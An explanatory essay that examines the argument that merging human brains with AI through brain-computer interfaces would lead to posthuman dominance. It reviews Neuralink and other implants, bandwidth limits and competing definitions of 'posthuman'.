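# Would merging human brains with AI make us posthuman, or push humans aside?

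## The proposal to merge with AI, and where it is said to lead

Merging with AI is a proposal for keeping humans relevant in a world of very capable machines. People would connect their brains to AI systems so closely that their ordinary thinking ran through both. Recalling a name or weighing a job offer would happen partly in neurons and partly in a machine, without the separate step of asking that a search engine requires. Nobody lives like this today, but some of the people who build AI and brain implants want it to happen, a few think it is inevitable, and they have been arguing for it publicly for about ten years.

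The dispute is over where merging with AI would lead. One argument is that it would lead to a society in which *posthumans* hold the power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word for a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. People who accept the argument this far still disagree about whether such a society would mean that humanity had changed or been replaced, and about what would happen to *biological humans*, the members of *Homo sapiens* whose brains stay unconnected to AI.

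### Brain-computer interfaces

The proposed hardware is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both.

Noland Arbaugh's implant is an example of reading. Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, and in January 2024 he became the first person to receive a device from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that directs movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and the implant sends the signals wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the computer's cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

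Other devices write to the brain instead of reading from it. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them into the brain, and deep-brain stimulation delivers pulses through implanted electrodes to help control Parkinson's disease. Columbia Engineering's *Brains and machines* gives both examples, along with a device from the Californian firm NeuroPace that does some of each, monitoring the brain for signs of a coming epileptic seizure and responding with stimulation. That exchange is very narrow. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, a survey of AI as a means of human enhancement, class "bi-directional" BCIs as a technology still in research and development. Merging would need signals to travel in both directions, because a device that only reads lets a person give a machine orders faster, but the machine's answer still has to come back through the eyes and ears.

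BCIs also differ in where their sensors are placed. Invasive devices use surgically implanted electrodes. Non-invasive ones measure brain activity from outside, for instance by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp. Erler and Müller explain that implants give a sharper reading but carry greater risks, including infection, haemorrhage and brain damage. This trade-off matters a good deal for the prediction that millions of healthy people will want implants.

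Almost all work on BCIs so far aims at therapy, which restores something a person has lost. Merging would be enhancement, which Erler and Müller define as improving someone's functioning beyond what counts as normal, or giving them a capability that normal humans lack. They don't think the line between therapy and enhancement is sharp. A paralysed person who steers a computer by thought has regained an ordinary ability, but by a means that no healthy person has. Musk intends to exploit this overlap, as described below.

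Erler and Müller discuss another distinction, between enhancing a person and giving them a useful tool. A calculator does multiplication for its owner without making them better at arithmetic. Someone who relies on a chatbot all day, or who has an implant, may likewise have a useful tool without being enhanced. In BCIs like Arbaugh's, the AI interprets brain signals but takes no part in the thinking behind them. In the strict sense of the term, Arbaugh has not merged with AI, although Vance presents him as the start of the Merge.

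### What the advocates propose

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out the idea in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He reported that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, with most guesses falling between 2025 and 2075. He doubted that it would happen in a single year, and wrote that the merge would be gradual and had already started. In his account, phones direct what we do and when, feeds determine how we feel, search engines determine what we think, and no single person understands the algorithms behind them any more. He called this process "co-evolution", because people improve the machines while the machines change people.

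This is odd evidence of a merger. Altman admits that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, and in a footnote he complains of losing his attention span and of being angry and unhappy more often. He sounds like someone being steered by software. His "merge" is also far looser than merging in the strict sense, since it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and even a close friend is a separate person. If phones and chatbots are enough, the merge has begun, but we can't conclude anything about posthumans from that.

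His reason for wanting it is firmer. Unless we destroy ourselves first, he expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. It would be better to have one team whose members care about each other's well-being, and so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative is that humans serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer; once the operating system is running, it has nothing left to do.)

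This works only if two conditions hold. The AI must want dominance, which Altman assumes, and the merge must include nearly everyone. If only half of humanity merged, two groups would again be competing for dominance, though both would be descended from us. Altman seems aware of the second difficulty, since he ends by calling for worldwide coordination, but he doesn't say what a successful merge would look like. He has since co-founded a brain-computer interface company called Merge Labs.

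Elon Musk argues that humans will be too slow to keep up with AI. "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind," he said at a presentation in July 2019, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Euronews (2019), covering the same evening, reported that he proposed merging the brain with AI, most likely through tiny wireless chips. Musk had founded Neuralink in 2016, and Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes medical uses as a stepping stone in his plans to a "long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence".

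Musk explained the mechanism in an August 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He argued that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over 24 hours, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody utters 86,400 tokens (roughly, words) in a day. A computer might communicate at trillions of bits per second. Musk said that even a kindly AI would get bored waiting for us, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is to make this communication faster, and he hoped to reach perhaps a million bits per second within about five years.

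The calculation is rough, because a word carries more than one bit, but even a tenfold correction would barely narrow a gap of that size. A bigger problem for Musk's remedy is that, by his own figures, a person with a megabit implant would still be a million times slower than a machine running at a terabit. It is also not obvious that slow output is what holds people back. Musk concedes that compressing a thought into a few words may be healthy, since it forces the speaker to work out what matters, and that people with more bandwidth would probably become more verbose.

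Perhaps the extra bandwidth is meant only to keep humans in charge, not to make them as quick as the machine. *human ai symbiosis*, a page on Muskwiki, a personal wiki about Musk, quotes him saying in the same interview that faster human output would help to "align collective human will with AI". He told Fridman that people might remain useful to a superintelligence as a "source of will". In his account, the limbic system, an old part of the brain, supplies the wants, and the much cleverer cortex works to satisfy them. Phones and laptops already form a third layer that serves both, which is why he says that we are cyborgs now. AI would extend that third layer. Four years earlier, in CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”* (2020), he had already envisioned symbiosis as the way to a world controlled by that combined will.

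Musk is more cautious about timing than his slogans suggest. He says that because surgery always carries some risk, the first users should be those with the most to gain, and that augmenting healthy people might be considered once thousands of patients have used the implants for years with minimal harm. But his business plan also makes use of the overlap between therapy and enhancement. "While we're in there, why not?" he said to Fridman about his wish to give paralysed patients communication speeds above the normal human rate from the outset.

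D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, presented the proposal at the TED conference in 2026 and used evolutionary biology to argue for it. In *Why humans should merge with AI*, he says that we need to "eat the AI", a phrase tied to his comparison of merging with the origin of mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria. Well over a billion years ago, one began living inside another cell, the two lineages became inseparable, and every animal and plant descends from that partnership. Biologists count this among the "major transitions", in which formerly independent organisms become parts of a larger one, and Phoenix thinks the merger of humans with AI is the next. *Reporting back from TED 2026* (Benson, 2026) records his summary of the stakes: "Mergers that succeed leave descendants. Mergers that fail leave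 fossils."

The comparison leaves open whether we would be the host cell or the bacterium, and "eat the AI" flatteringly assumes we would be the host. Like Altman and Musk, Phoenix recommends merging, but he also predicts that people who refuse at first will eventually give in. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026), reproducing part of a Politico article that was itself sceptical of any imminent merger, quotes him as saying that someone at work will get the chip first, that you will hold out for a while as you did with the smartphone, and that eventually you won't. He says "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with."

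### The argument in four premises

None of these men sets his case out in steps. Put together, though, what they say yields an argument whose conclusion some of them would welcome and their critics dread:

1. AI will outperform unaided humans at most work and most decisions.
2. Many people will therefore connect their brains to AI.
3. A deep enough connection makes those people posthuman.
4. Posthumans will hold most of the power.

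So widespread merging moves society toward a future dominated by posthumans.

"Dominated" here refers to power rather than headcount, so a small merged class could dominate a large unmerged population. The conclusion is also about direction rather than timing, and it would still hold if deep merging turned out to be a century away.

The first premise already has some support. Erler and Müller point to AlphaZero, a Google program that vastly surpasses people at Go, chess and shogi, and add that a collection of such narrow systems would be enough to threaten the relevance of many human occupations. Companies are also working on AI that would surpass people more generally. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang leads a programme at Meta to build superintelligent systems. These examples don't establish that AI will beat us at most work and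 most decisions, so the premise remains an assumption. It is reasonable to grant for the sake of argument, because without it there would be little reason to merge.

Whether people would then connect their brains depends on what they will tolerate. Some are keen. Olson reports that Wang wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. But Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019 that surgical implants in healthy people were unlikely in the near future, since American regulators want benefits that far outweigh the risks. Phoenix's smartphone example is a poor guide here, because getting a smartphone doesn't require brain surgery and anyone can put it away.

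The obstacle is smaller if the devices sit outside the skull. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay in favour of Altman's idea, expects a spectrum of ways to merge and suggests that non-invasive devices may be enough, in which case people might adopt them much as they adopted earphones. Pressure from others could matter as much as people's own desire for the devices. Some Chinese schools have already tried out an EEG headband that shows teachers how attentive their pupils are, and Erler and Müller expect that employers might push similar devices on their staff. They see less danger of civilians being forced to have implants, at least for the foreseeable future. Although *Humanity's Next Leap* supports merging, it argues that people have a right to stay out, and its greatest worry is that they may not be able to.

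The inference marked by "therefore" also has a gap. AI's superiority gives people a reason to merge only if they believe that merging would help them keep up, and that belief could be wrong. The same essay calls augmentation "likely the only way" to cope with what AI will unleash, then admits that we have no idea whether it would let us keep pace. The belief is enough for the second premise, since people buy things for weaker reasons, but the claim about power requires the belief to be true.

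Whether connecting a brain to AI would make someone posthuman depends on what counts as "deep enough". In *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, a long account of the company on Wait But Why, Tim Urban wrote that Musk's other ventures aim to change what future humans will do, while Neuralink "wants to redefine what future humans will be". This is still an aim, since moving a cursor by thought does not give anyone a capacity far beyond the present human range. Eyesight that took in radar and ultraviolet, which Musk described to Fridman as a later possibility, comes closer. Memory or reasoning that ran on a data centre would surely qualify, provided that it was the person's own and not a service they had access to.

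The last premise is the least secure of the four, and advocates do the least to defend it. If merged people outthink everyone else because of the AI attached to them, an AI on its own would have the same advantage and would not be slowed down by a human brain. Power might then pass to machines or their owners, and merged people would fall behind too, though somewhat less than everyone else. To prevent this, the human part must contribute something that the AI lacks or cannot do without. Musk suggests that this is will, which may be a good answer, but wanting something does not give a person control over the system that pursues it. His "combined will of the people of Earth" would also require nearly everyone to be connected and their wishes to count roughly equally.

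Someone who accepts all four premises still faces two questions. One is whether the posthumans would be us. Altman says that we will be the first species to design its own descendants, and Phoenix's successful mergers also leave descendants, but the word could mean beings who continue us or beings who only come after us. The philosopher Émile Torres holds that merging would amount to extinction. Settling the question requires a test that distinguishes a *gradual transition*, in which the later beings continue the earlier people or their community, from a *replacement*, in which other beings take their place without continuing them. The test can't be whether the change is slow, because a replacement can be slow too.

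The other question is who would be *marginalised*, meaning who would lose real influence over their own lives and over society, even if they survived and lived in comfort. It could be the people who never merge, or the human part of those who do, if the AI came to make the decisions and the brain only approved them. Altman's idea of a single team implies that nobody would be marginalised. Answering one question does not settle the other, because the posthumans might be our true continuation and still shut out everyone who had declined the implant.

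## What brain-computer interfaces can do now

Merging would require a brain and an AI to exchange a lot of information during ordinary thinking. Present implants carry far less. They detect when a few dozen paralysed people intend to move a hand or say a word, and a computer acts on that intention, but almost nothing returns to the brain through the implant.

### From intention to cursor

Noland Arbaugh's implant has 1,024 electrodes, 16 on each of 64 threads that went a few millimetres into his motor cortex, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Arbaugh can't move his hand, but he can still try to. El Español's *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (2026), about wheelchair users with the same implant, explains that neurons still fire when someone tries to move, even if the body does not respond. The implant sends these signals to a computer.

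A decoder is machine-learning software that turns patterns of neural firing into cursor movements. It must first be calibrated for each user. During calibration, the user attempts known movements, and the software learns which firing goes with which movement. It can then infer the intended movement from the firing many times a second.

Arbaugh then watches the cursor and corrects it, much as anyone does with a mouse. According to Neuralink's announcements, as summarized in the French fan magazine Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, users begin by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. Their only feedback is what they see on the screen.

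The device detects a decision only when it is about to become a movement. When Arbaugh plays chess, he chooses his move in the ordinary way, and the implant registers only his attempt to steer the cursor to the piece. The same signal can control other devices. The wheelchair users move a cursor over live video from a camera on the chair. Moving it up drives the chair forward, and moving it down reverses the chair. When the user's concentration lapses, the cursor drifts back to the centre and the chair rolls to a stop.

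Arbaugh's implant nearly failed because most of its threads came loose. He noticed it working badly about a month after the operation. Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент* cites a May 2024 Wall Street Journal interview in which he recalled crying. Neuralink told him that only about 15% of the threads had stayed in place and that his brain had moved up to three times as much as the company expected. Popular Science reports that around 870 electrodes had stopped working. Arbaugh asked whether Neuralink could remove, fix or replace the implant, and its medical team said it would rather avoid another brain operation.

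After Neuralink changed the software, Arbaugh recovered most of the control he had lost. The company planned to implant the threads eight millimetres deep in later patients, compared with three to five in Arbaugh. The second recipient, Alex, was moving a cursor within five minutes of connecting, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*.

It is impressive that Arbaugh could get by on some 150 electrodes, but controlling a cursor takes only a direction, a speed and a click. Aleph's blog post *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph considers that plenty for a cursor and far too little for thoughts, which are spread all over the brain. The company is developing a rival technology and has an interest in promoting it, but its point about coverage is hard to dispute.

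Arbaugh, the first participant, still uses the implant heavily. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that he had recorded more than 9,000 hours by October 2026, which works out to roughly nine hours a day since his surgery.

Few people have received Neuralink's brain implant. The company reported "30+ participants" on 25 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). It also said that the FDA, the American regulator, had approved a larger "pivotal" trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary muscles. The implant is still experimental and not on sale.

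According to *Neuralink statistics*, a tally by the fan site ElonX, Neuralink reportedly showed investors a plan for 38 people to have implants by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. The actual total at the end of 2025 was 19. That New Year's Eve, Musk promised "high-volume production" during 2026, as Fierce Biotech reported in *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). By late November, at least eleven more people had received implants. Production can grow faster than a clinical trial, but the number of people with implants does not yet support the prediction that many people will connect their brains to AI.

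### What bits per second measure

Researchers usually score cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square out of 32 conveys five bits. In the standard test the computer highlights one square in a grid, the user moves the cursor there and selects it, and the computer highlights another. The usual formula for the score is:

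bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. The formula uses N − 1 because it treats the grid as an on-screen keyboard with one key reserved for "delete". It subtracts the errors because a person typing on that keyboard would need one correct selection to undo each wrong one.

Suppose a user faces 36 squares and makes 60 correct and 4 incorrect selections in 60 seconds. Subtracting the incorrect selections from the correct ones leaves 56. Multiplying 56 by the base-2 logarithm of 35, about 5.13, gives 287 bits, or about 4.8 bits per second.

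Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, which it called a world record for a human using a BCI to control a cursor, and 8.0 in later sessions. Three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study had reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh later improved to 9.51 with only 15% of his electrodes active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*

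In 2026, a participant known as P15 achieved the best published score to date, 11.32 bits per second. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that three participants beat Neuralink's previous record of 10.39. Neuralink claims that P15 outperforms most able-bodied people, and says that an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second.

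Chip.pl is right to be cautious about the number, because it comes from the company's own technical publication and laboratories differ in the tasks they set and how they count. Grid size alone makes a large difference. By the formula above, a score of 11.32 takes 2.2 correct selections a second on a grid of 36 squares, but fewer than 1.2 a second on a grid of 900. Either rate would be remarkable for someone who can't move their hands.

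The same announcement also reported a less glamorous advance in calibration, which may matter more. Recorded brain signals drift from day to day, so a decoder gets worse over the course of a week, and Neuralink's participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on recalibration. The company trained software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find the stable patterns underneath the drift, without anyone labelling what the user had been trying to do. Some participants could then cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

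Merging with AI would require a reliable implant, though not record-setting cursor control, because nobody could routinely think through a device that needed retuning every morning. The electrodes themselves can last for years. Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, followed 14 people with an older type of implant, the Utah array, and found that most of the arrays kept detecting the intention to move, for up to 7.3 years.

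### Speech and typing

A speech BCI detects attempts to move the lips, tongue and larynx. The most accurate result comes from BrainGate, a consortium of American universities and hospitals. One man with ALS used its implant at home for nearly two years without researchers present, and the system decoded his attempted speech with over 99% word accuracy. This account comes from *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, a blog post by Paradromics, which is developing its own implant. The post cites the consortium's paper in *Nature Medicine*.

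Brain-computer interfaces that decode speech quickly can still make many errors. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded one woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. When she could use a large vocabulary, nearly one word in four was wrong. Because the result comes from a single participant, it is hard to tell how well the next patient would do.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that reads a user's attempted finger movements and predicts which keys they would have hit on a normal keyboard. The better of the two people who tried it typed 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink claims up to 40 words per minute from participants who assign letters to ten imagined fingers.

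Speech decoders also rely on language models. Most first guess the phonemes, the individual sounds of a word, and then pass these guesses to a model that predicts which words tend to follow which. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* presents a single network that converts brain signals into text, and reports that what the network learned from attempted speech carried over to imagined speech. In both designs, some of the accuracy comes from the predictability of English rather than from the brain signal. If the signal is ambiguous between "I want water" and "I want daughter", the system will output "I want water".

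This is the closest any of these systems comes to an AI taking part in someone's sentence. But the AI's task is to recover the words the person was already trying to say, and the speaker can see when it gets them wrong. In some cursor experiments, the AI does more and shares control with the user. Neuralink is also pursuing imagined speech in a trial called VOICE, and has demonstrated turning a patient's silent speech into audio in the voice he had before his illness. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still pending.

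Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* reports that Neuralink is also testing an agent that runs on Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI. The user thinks "Hey Neuralink", and the agent carries out a task. The implant replaces the microphone of a voice assistant, but the user still has to ask and then read or hear the answer, so the user and the AI have not merged.

### Is a faster channel what people lack?

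Musk's case for merging depends on the idea that human output is too slow. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, he predicted that brain-computer interfaces would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, on the way to a megabit. The record has since risen from 9.51 to 11.32 bits per second. A megabit per second would be nearly 90,000 times the current record.

Better hardware might close some of that gap. Paradromics claims a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its implant, which it says is 10 to 20 times the rates from BrainGate's and Neuralink's trials. But the benchmark measures how much information the device can collect from neurons, not how fast a person can choose targets, and nobody knows whether a person could make deliberate choices at anything like that rate.

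Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, think a person could not. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the person is doing. They take a skilled performance, work out how many possibilities the person was choosing between at each moment, and divide by the time taken. An expert typist, for example, types about 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so repetitive that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They found figures of the same order for speech, solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded and memory contests.

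The senses take in vastly more than this. As Paradromics summarises it, Zheng and Meister's proposed explanation is that an "outer brain" handles the large amount of detail coming from the senses and going to the muscles, while an "inner brain" reduces it to the few bits a person needs to act.

If Zheng and Meister are right, most of a megabit channel would go unused. A healthy person who speaks or types well already sends nearly all the information they have to send, and Zheng and Meister remark that Musk could just use a telephone. The implant restored a channel that Arbaugh had lost, but it would only duplicate an existing one for someone with working hands.

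P15's score of 11.32 is above 10, but it does not refute Zheng and Meister because the two numbers measure different things. In the grid test, the computer chooses the target and the user only has to reach it, whereas a typist decides what to write. By Zheng and Meister's method, the better typist in the keyboard study, who reached 22 words per minute, would score a little under 2 bits per second.

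An obvious objection to Zheng and Meister's estimate is that it leaves out most of what the brain does. Walking across a room or catching a glass involves continuous adjustments to dozens of joints, and Paradromics says coordinating them requires 465 bits per second. A BCI that controlled a whole robotic body would have to transmit data at that rate. Zheng and Meister can reply that people don't deliberate over those adjustments, and Musk's worry was about communicating with AI, not controlling movement.

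A better objection is that behaviour might be a poor guide to thought. People often feel that they have a whole scene or argument in mind but can express it only one word at a time. If so, their speech is slower than their thought. The memory contests are evidence against this, since memorising a shuffled pack of cards is slow even though it takes no speaking or typing. But that evidence isn't conclusive, because memorising is only one kind of thinking.

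On balance, the estimate seriously weakens the argument that people need a faster output channel. It doesn't rule out a more ambitious version of the proposal, in which the AI would join in while a thought was still forming. That would take far more than bandwidth, because the device would have to track activity throughout the brain and send signals back into it.

### Writing into the brain

Devices that stimulate the nervous system have been used in patients for longer than implants that control a cursor, but the information they deliver is crude. Cochlear implants work as well as they do partly because the fibres of the auditory nerve are arranged by pitch, so engineers know where to stimulate for a high note. Deep-brain stimulation changes how a circuit behaves without conveying any information. This helps with tremor, and some patients also say that they feel like a different person.

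Researchers trying to write detailed information into the brain have worked hardest on vision. In 2021 a Spanish team reported on a woman, blind for 16 years, who had 96 electrodes implanted in her visual cortex for six months. Stimulating one electrode made her see a point of light, and stimulating several together let her recognise some letters. This was a real achievement, though she could see only about as much detail as a very small dot-matrix display can show.

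The largest success in artificial vision has come from an implant in the eye rather than the brain. PRIMA, made by the American company Science Corporation, sits under the retina and stimulates the surviving cells there. In a trial published in October 2025, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year gained a meaningful amount of central vision. The eye's own wiring handles the difficult task of passing the signal on in a form the brain can interpret.

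Research on memory has come closer to thought. In 2018 American researchers recorded from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. They modelled the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns while the patients looked at new images. Recall improved by roughly a third. The stimulation helped patients store what they were seeing but did not add information they hadn't seen.

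Reading from the brain is easier than writing to it because a decoder can find a useful correlation between neural firing and movement without anyone knowing how the motor cortex works, and the user can correct the remaining errors. To write a thought, an engineer would have to know which neurons to activate, and in what order, for a particular person to understand it. Nobody knows that for even a simple sentence. Current from an electrode also excites whatever neurons are nearby. For now, an AI would have to show someone its answer on a screen rather than send it directly to their brain.

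Neuralink has patented a gentler way to connect to the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which technicians grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where the neurons grow fibres into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read signals from the new neurons, and light would send signals to them. The patent, dated 17 November 2026, protects the idea but is not evidence that it works in a person. Even if it did work, researchers would still need to know which signals to send.

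### Adding to the brain and replacing parts of it

All of these devices add to the brain without replacing any of it. Neuralink's chip replaces a small piece of skull bone, according to Fierce Biotech, and its threads push brain tissue aside. The neurons in the patent would be added to the existing ones. When most of Arbaugh's threads came loose, he lost the use of his cursor, which was miserable for him, but he could remember, reason and play chess as well as before.

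No implant in human use does the work of a missing piece of cortex. A device that did would take over from neurons that had died or that a surgeon had removed, and if it stopped, the person would lose whatever that part of the brain had been doing. Philosophers often discuss replacing neurons with artificial parts, one at a time. Improving an add-on such as Neuralink's does not by itself lead to such a replacement, because an engineer can build an excellent cursor decoder without learning what any given neuron contributes to a thought, while building a replacement would require that knowledge.

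A person who merged with AI through an add-on would still have a complete human brain and could, in principle, switch the AI off. The more of their thinking they had handed over to the AI, the more they would lose by switching it off.

### Merge Labs and devices without electrodes

Altman's company, Merge Labs, wants to avoid the surgery. It announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, and Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) names OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video-game developer Gabe Newell among the investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Altman co-founded the company "in a personal capacity". He also runs OpenAI, so he is on both sides of the investment. The other founders include Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, all established BCI researchers.

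Merge says it will connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", send and receive information by means such as ultrasound, and avoid putting implants into brain tissue. It wants a high-bandwidth interface that works with advanced AI and is safe enough for anyone to use. These are aims, and Merge had no human results to show when it launched. Observer quotes it as thinking "in decades rather than years".

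OpenAI will help with what it calls scientific foundation models, large AI systems trained on research data. It also expects the interfaces to need AI that can interpret a user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". That is sensible engineering, but it fits poorly with the promise of much higher bandwidth, because the poorer the signal, the more the AI has to guess what the person wants.

In June 2026 the company Aleph published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made with ultrasound through the intact skull. Aleph hopes to track thinking through blood flow, which increases around active neurons, but its image shows only the vessels. Researchers have already obtained good measurements of brain activity with ultrasound where part of the skull was missing. The main difficulty is doing so through bone. Blood flow also takes seconds to respond,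 which is slow for an interface meant to be faster than a keyboard.

Subsense, a Californian start-up, proposes to deliver magnetically controlled nanoparticles to the brain through the nose and to read and stimulate neurons with a cap full of coils. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea that humans will transcend their biology through technology, joined as an adviser in September 2026 and said that he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still doing preclinical work, including some experiments on mice. The cap at the launch event was a non-working mock-up.

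## When a person with a brain implant counts as posthuman

The third premise of the argument is that a deep enough connection to AI would make a person posthuman. Noland Arbaugh can steer a cursor through his implant, but that does not make him posthuman. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what "posthuman" means and partly on whether an ability that comes from an AI can belong to the person connected to it.

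### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, applies the word to "a being that has at least one posthuman capacity", which he explains as "a general central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being", where that human being has to manage "without recourse to new technological means". He lists three general central capacities:

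- *Healthspan* is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body.
- *Cognition* covers general abilities such as memory, reasoning and attention, along with special ones such as understanding mathematics or appreciating music and humour.
- *Emotion* is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

He does not claim the list is complete. One posthuman capacity is enough, so someone still vigorous at 170 would be posthuman even with an ordinary mind, whether the cause was drugs, genes or a machine. For people who merge with AI, cognition is the capacity most likely to change.

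Bostrom compares a person's abilities with the best that any human can do. A forgetful person who acquired a memory champion's recall would improve enormously but still be within the human range. Bostrom does not specify how far beyond that range counts as "greatly" exceeding it.

His definition refers to "a being", which does not have to be human, so a superintelligent machine with no connection to a human brain would seem to qualify. If so, posthumans could come to dominate society without anyone having merged with AI, and the argument's conclusion would be true for a reason unrelated to its premises. The abstract of a reprint, *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2013), begins the definition with "a human being" instead. The argument requires this narrower definition because its third premise is about what happens to people.

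The definition also needs a date for "current" and "new." If they always refer to 2006, when Bostrom first circulated the paper, then any ability people gain from today's technology, such as asking a phone to explain a contract, could count toward being posthuman. If the baseline moves with time, new abilities become ordinary human ones, and people could keep adding to them indefinitely without ever becoming posthuman. A fixed baseline suits the argument better, because with a moving one, merged people would stop being posthuman as soon as implants became common.

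### Other definitions

The philosopher Nicholas Agar classifies enhancements rather than the beings they produce. He calls an enhancement *radical* if it raises an attribute or ability to a level that greatly exceeds what is currently possible for humans, and *moderate* if the result stays within or close to the human range. His threshold is about the same as Bostrom's, but he applies it to more abilities. One of his examples is running a marathon in fifteen minutes, and running probably isn't a general central capacity in Bostrom's sense. Likewise, the ultraviolet eyesight that Musk has described would be a radical enhancement but would not clearly make its owner posthuman. The two philosophers disagree mostly about whether people should cross this threshold. Agar opposes the most ambitious kinds of enhancement, while Bostrom thinks that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman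 in some way.

On a biological definition, a posthuman is a descendant of humans who no longer belongs to *Homo sapiens*. Biologists mostly sort animals into species by ancestry and by which of them can breed together, so an implant wouldn't change a person's species, and that person's children would be born without one. This definition is clear but of little use in an argument about power, because someone could think a thousand times faster than everybody else and still be *Homo sapiens*.

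Scholars in the humanities, such as N. Katherine Hayles, use "posthuman" to refer to a critique of human-centred thought, especially the idea that a person is a self-contained mind in command of its tools. Bostrom notes that this concept is completely different from his own. In the humanities sense, a brain implant could not make anyone posthuman, because the word refers to a way of understanding people rather than a kind of person.

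### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six people. It leaves out the humanities' use of the term, which does not sort people into human and posthuman.

| Case | Posthuman (Bostrom)? | Radically enhanced (Agar)? | No longer *Homo sapiens*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deaf person with a cochlear implant | No | No | No |
| A paralysed person moving a cursor | No | No | No |
| Someone using a strong AI on a phone | Only if the AI's abilities are the user's | Only if the AI's abilities are the user's | No |
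| Someone using the same AI through an implant | Only if the AI's abilities are the user's | Only if the AI's abilities are the user's | No |
| Someone with a memory prosthesis ten times better than any human memory | Yes, if it works as memory | Yes, if it works as memory | No |
| Someone with chips in place of half the brain | Only if their abilities greatly exceed the human range | Only if their abilities greatly exceed the human range | No, going by ancestry |

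Cochlear implants generally give poorer hearing than a healthy ear. The best users of brain implants that control a cursor may be slightly quicker than someone with a mouse, but pointing is not a central capacity, and the advantage would be too small to make them posthuman.

The memory prosthesis looks like the clearest case of a posthuman, because memory is on Bostrom's list and ten times the human maximum must count as greatly exceeding it. No such device is close to being built. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) mentions an artificial hippocampus under development at the University of Southern California, but it is meant to help people with severe memory impairment form new memories. The paper also discusses SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes photographs at intervals throughout the day. A wearer soon has a more detailed record of their days than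 anyone could remember, yet it would be odd to credit them with a superhuman memory. The prosthesis would make someone posthuman only if its contents came back to them in something like the way memories do.

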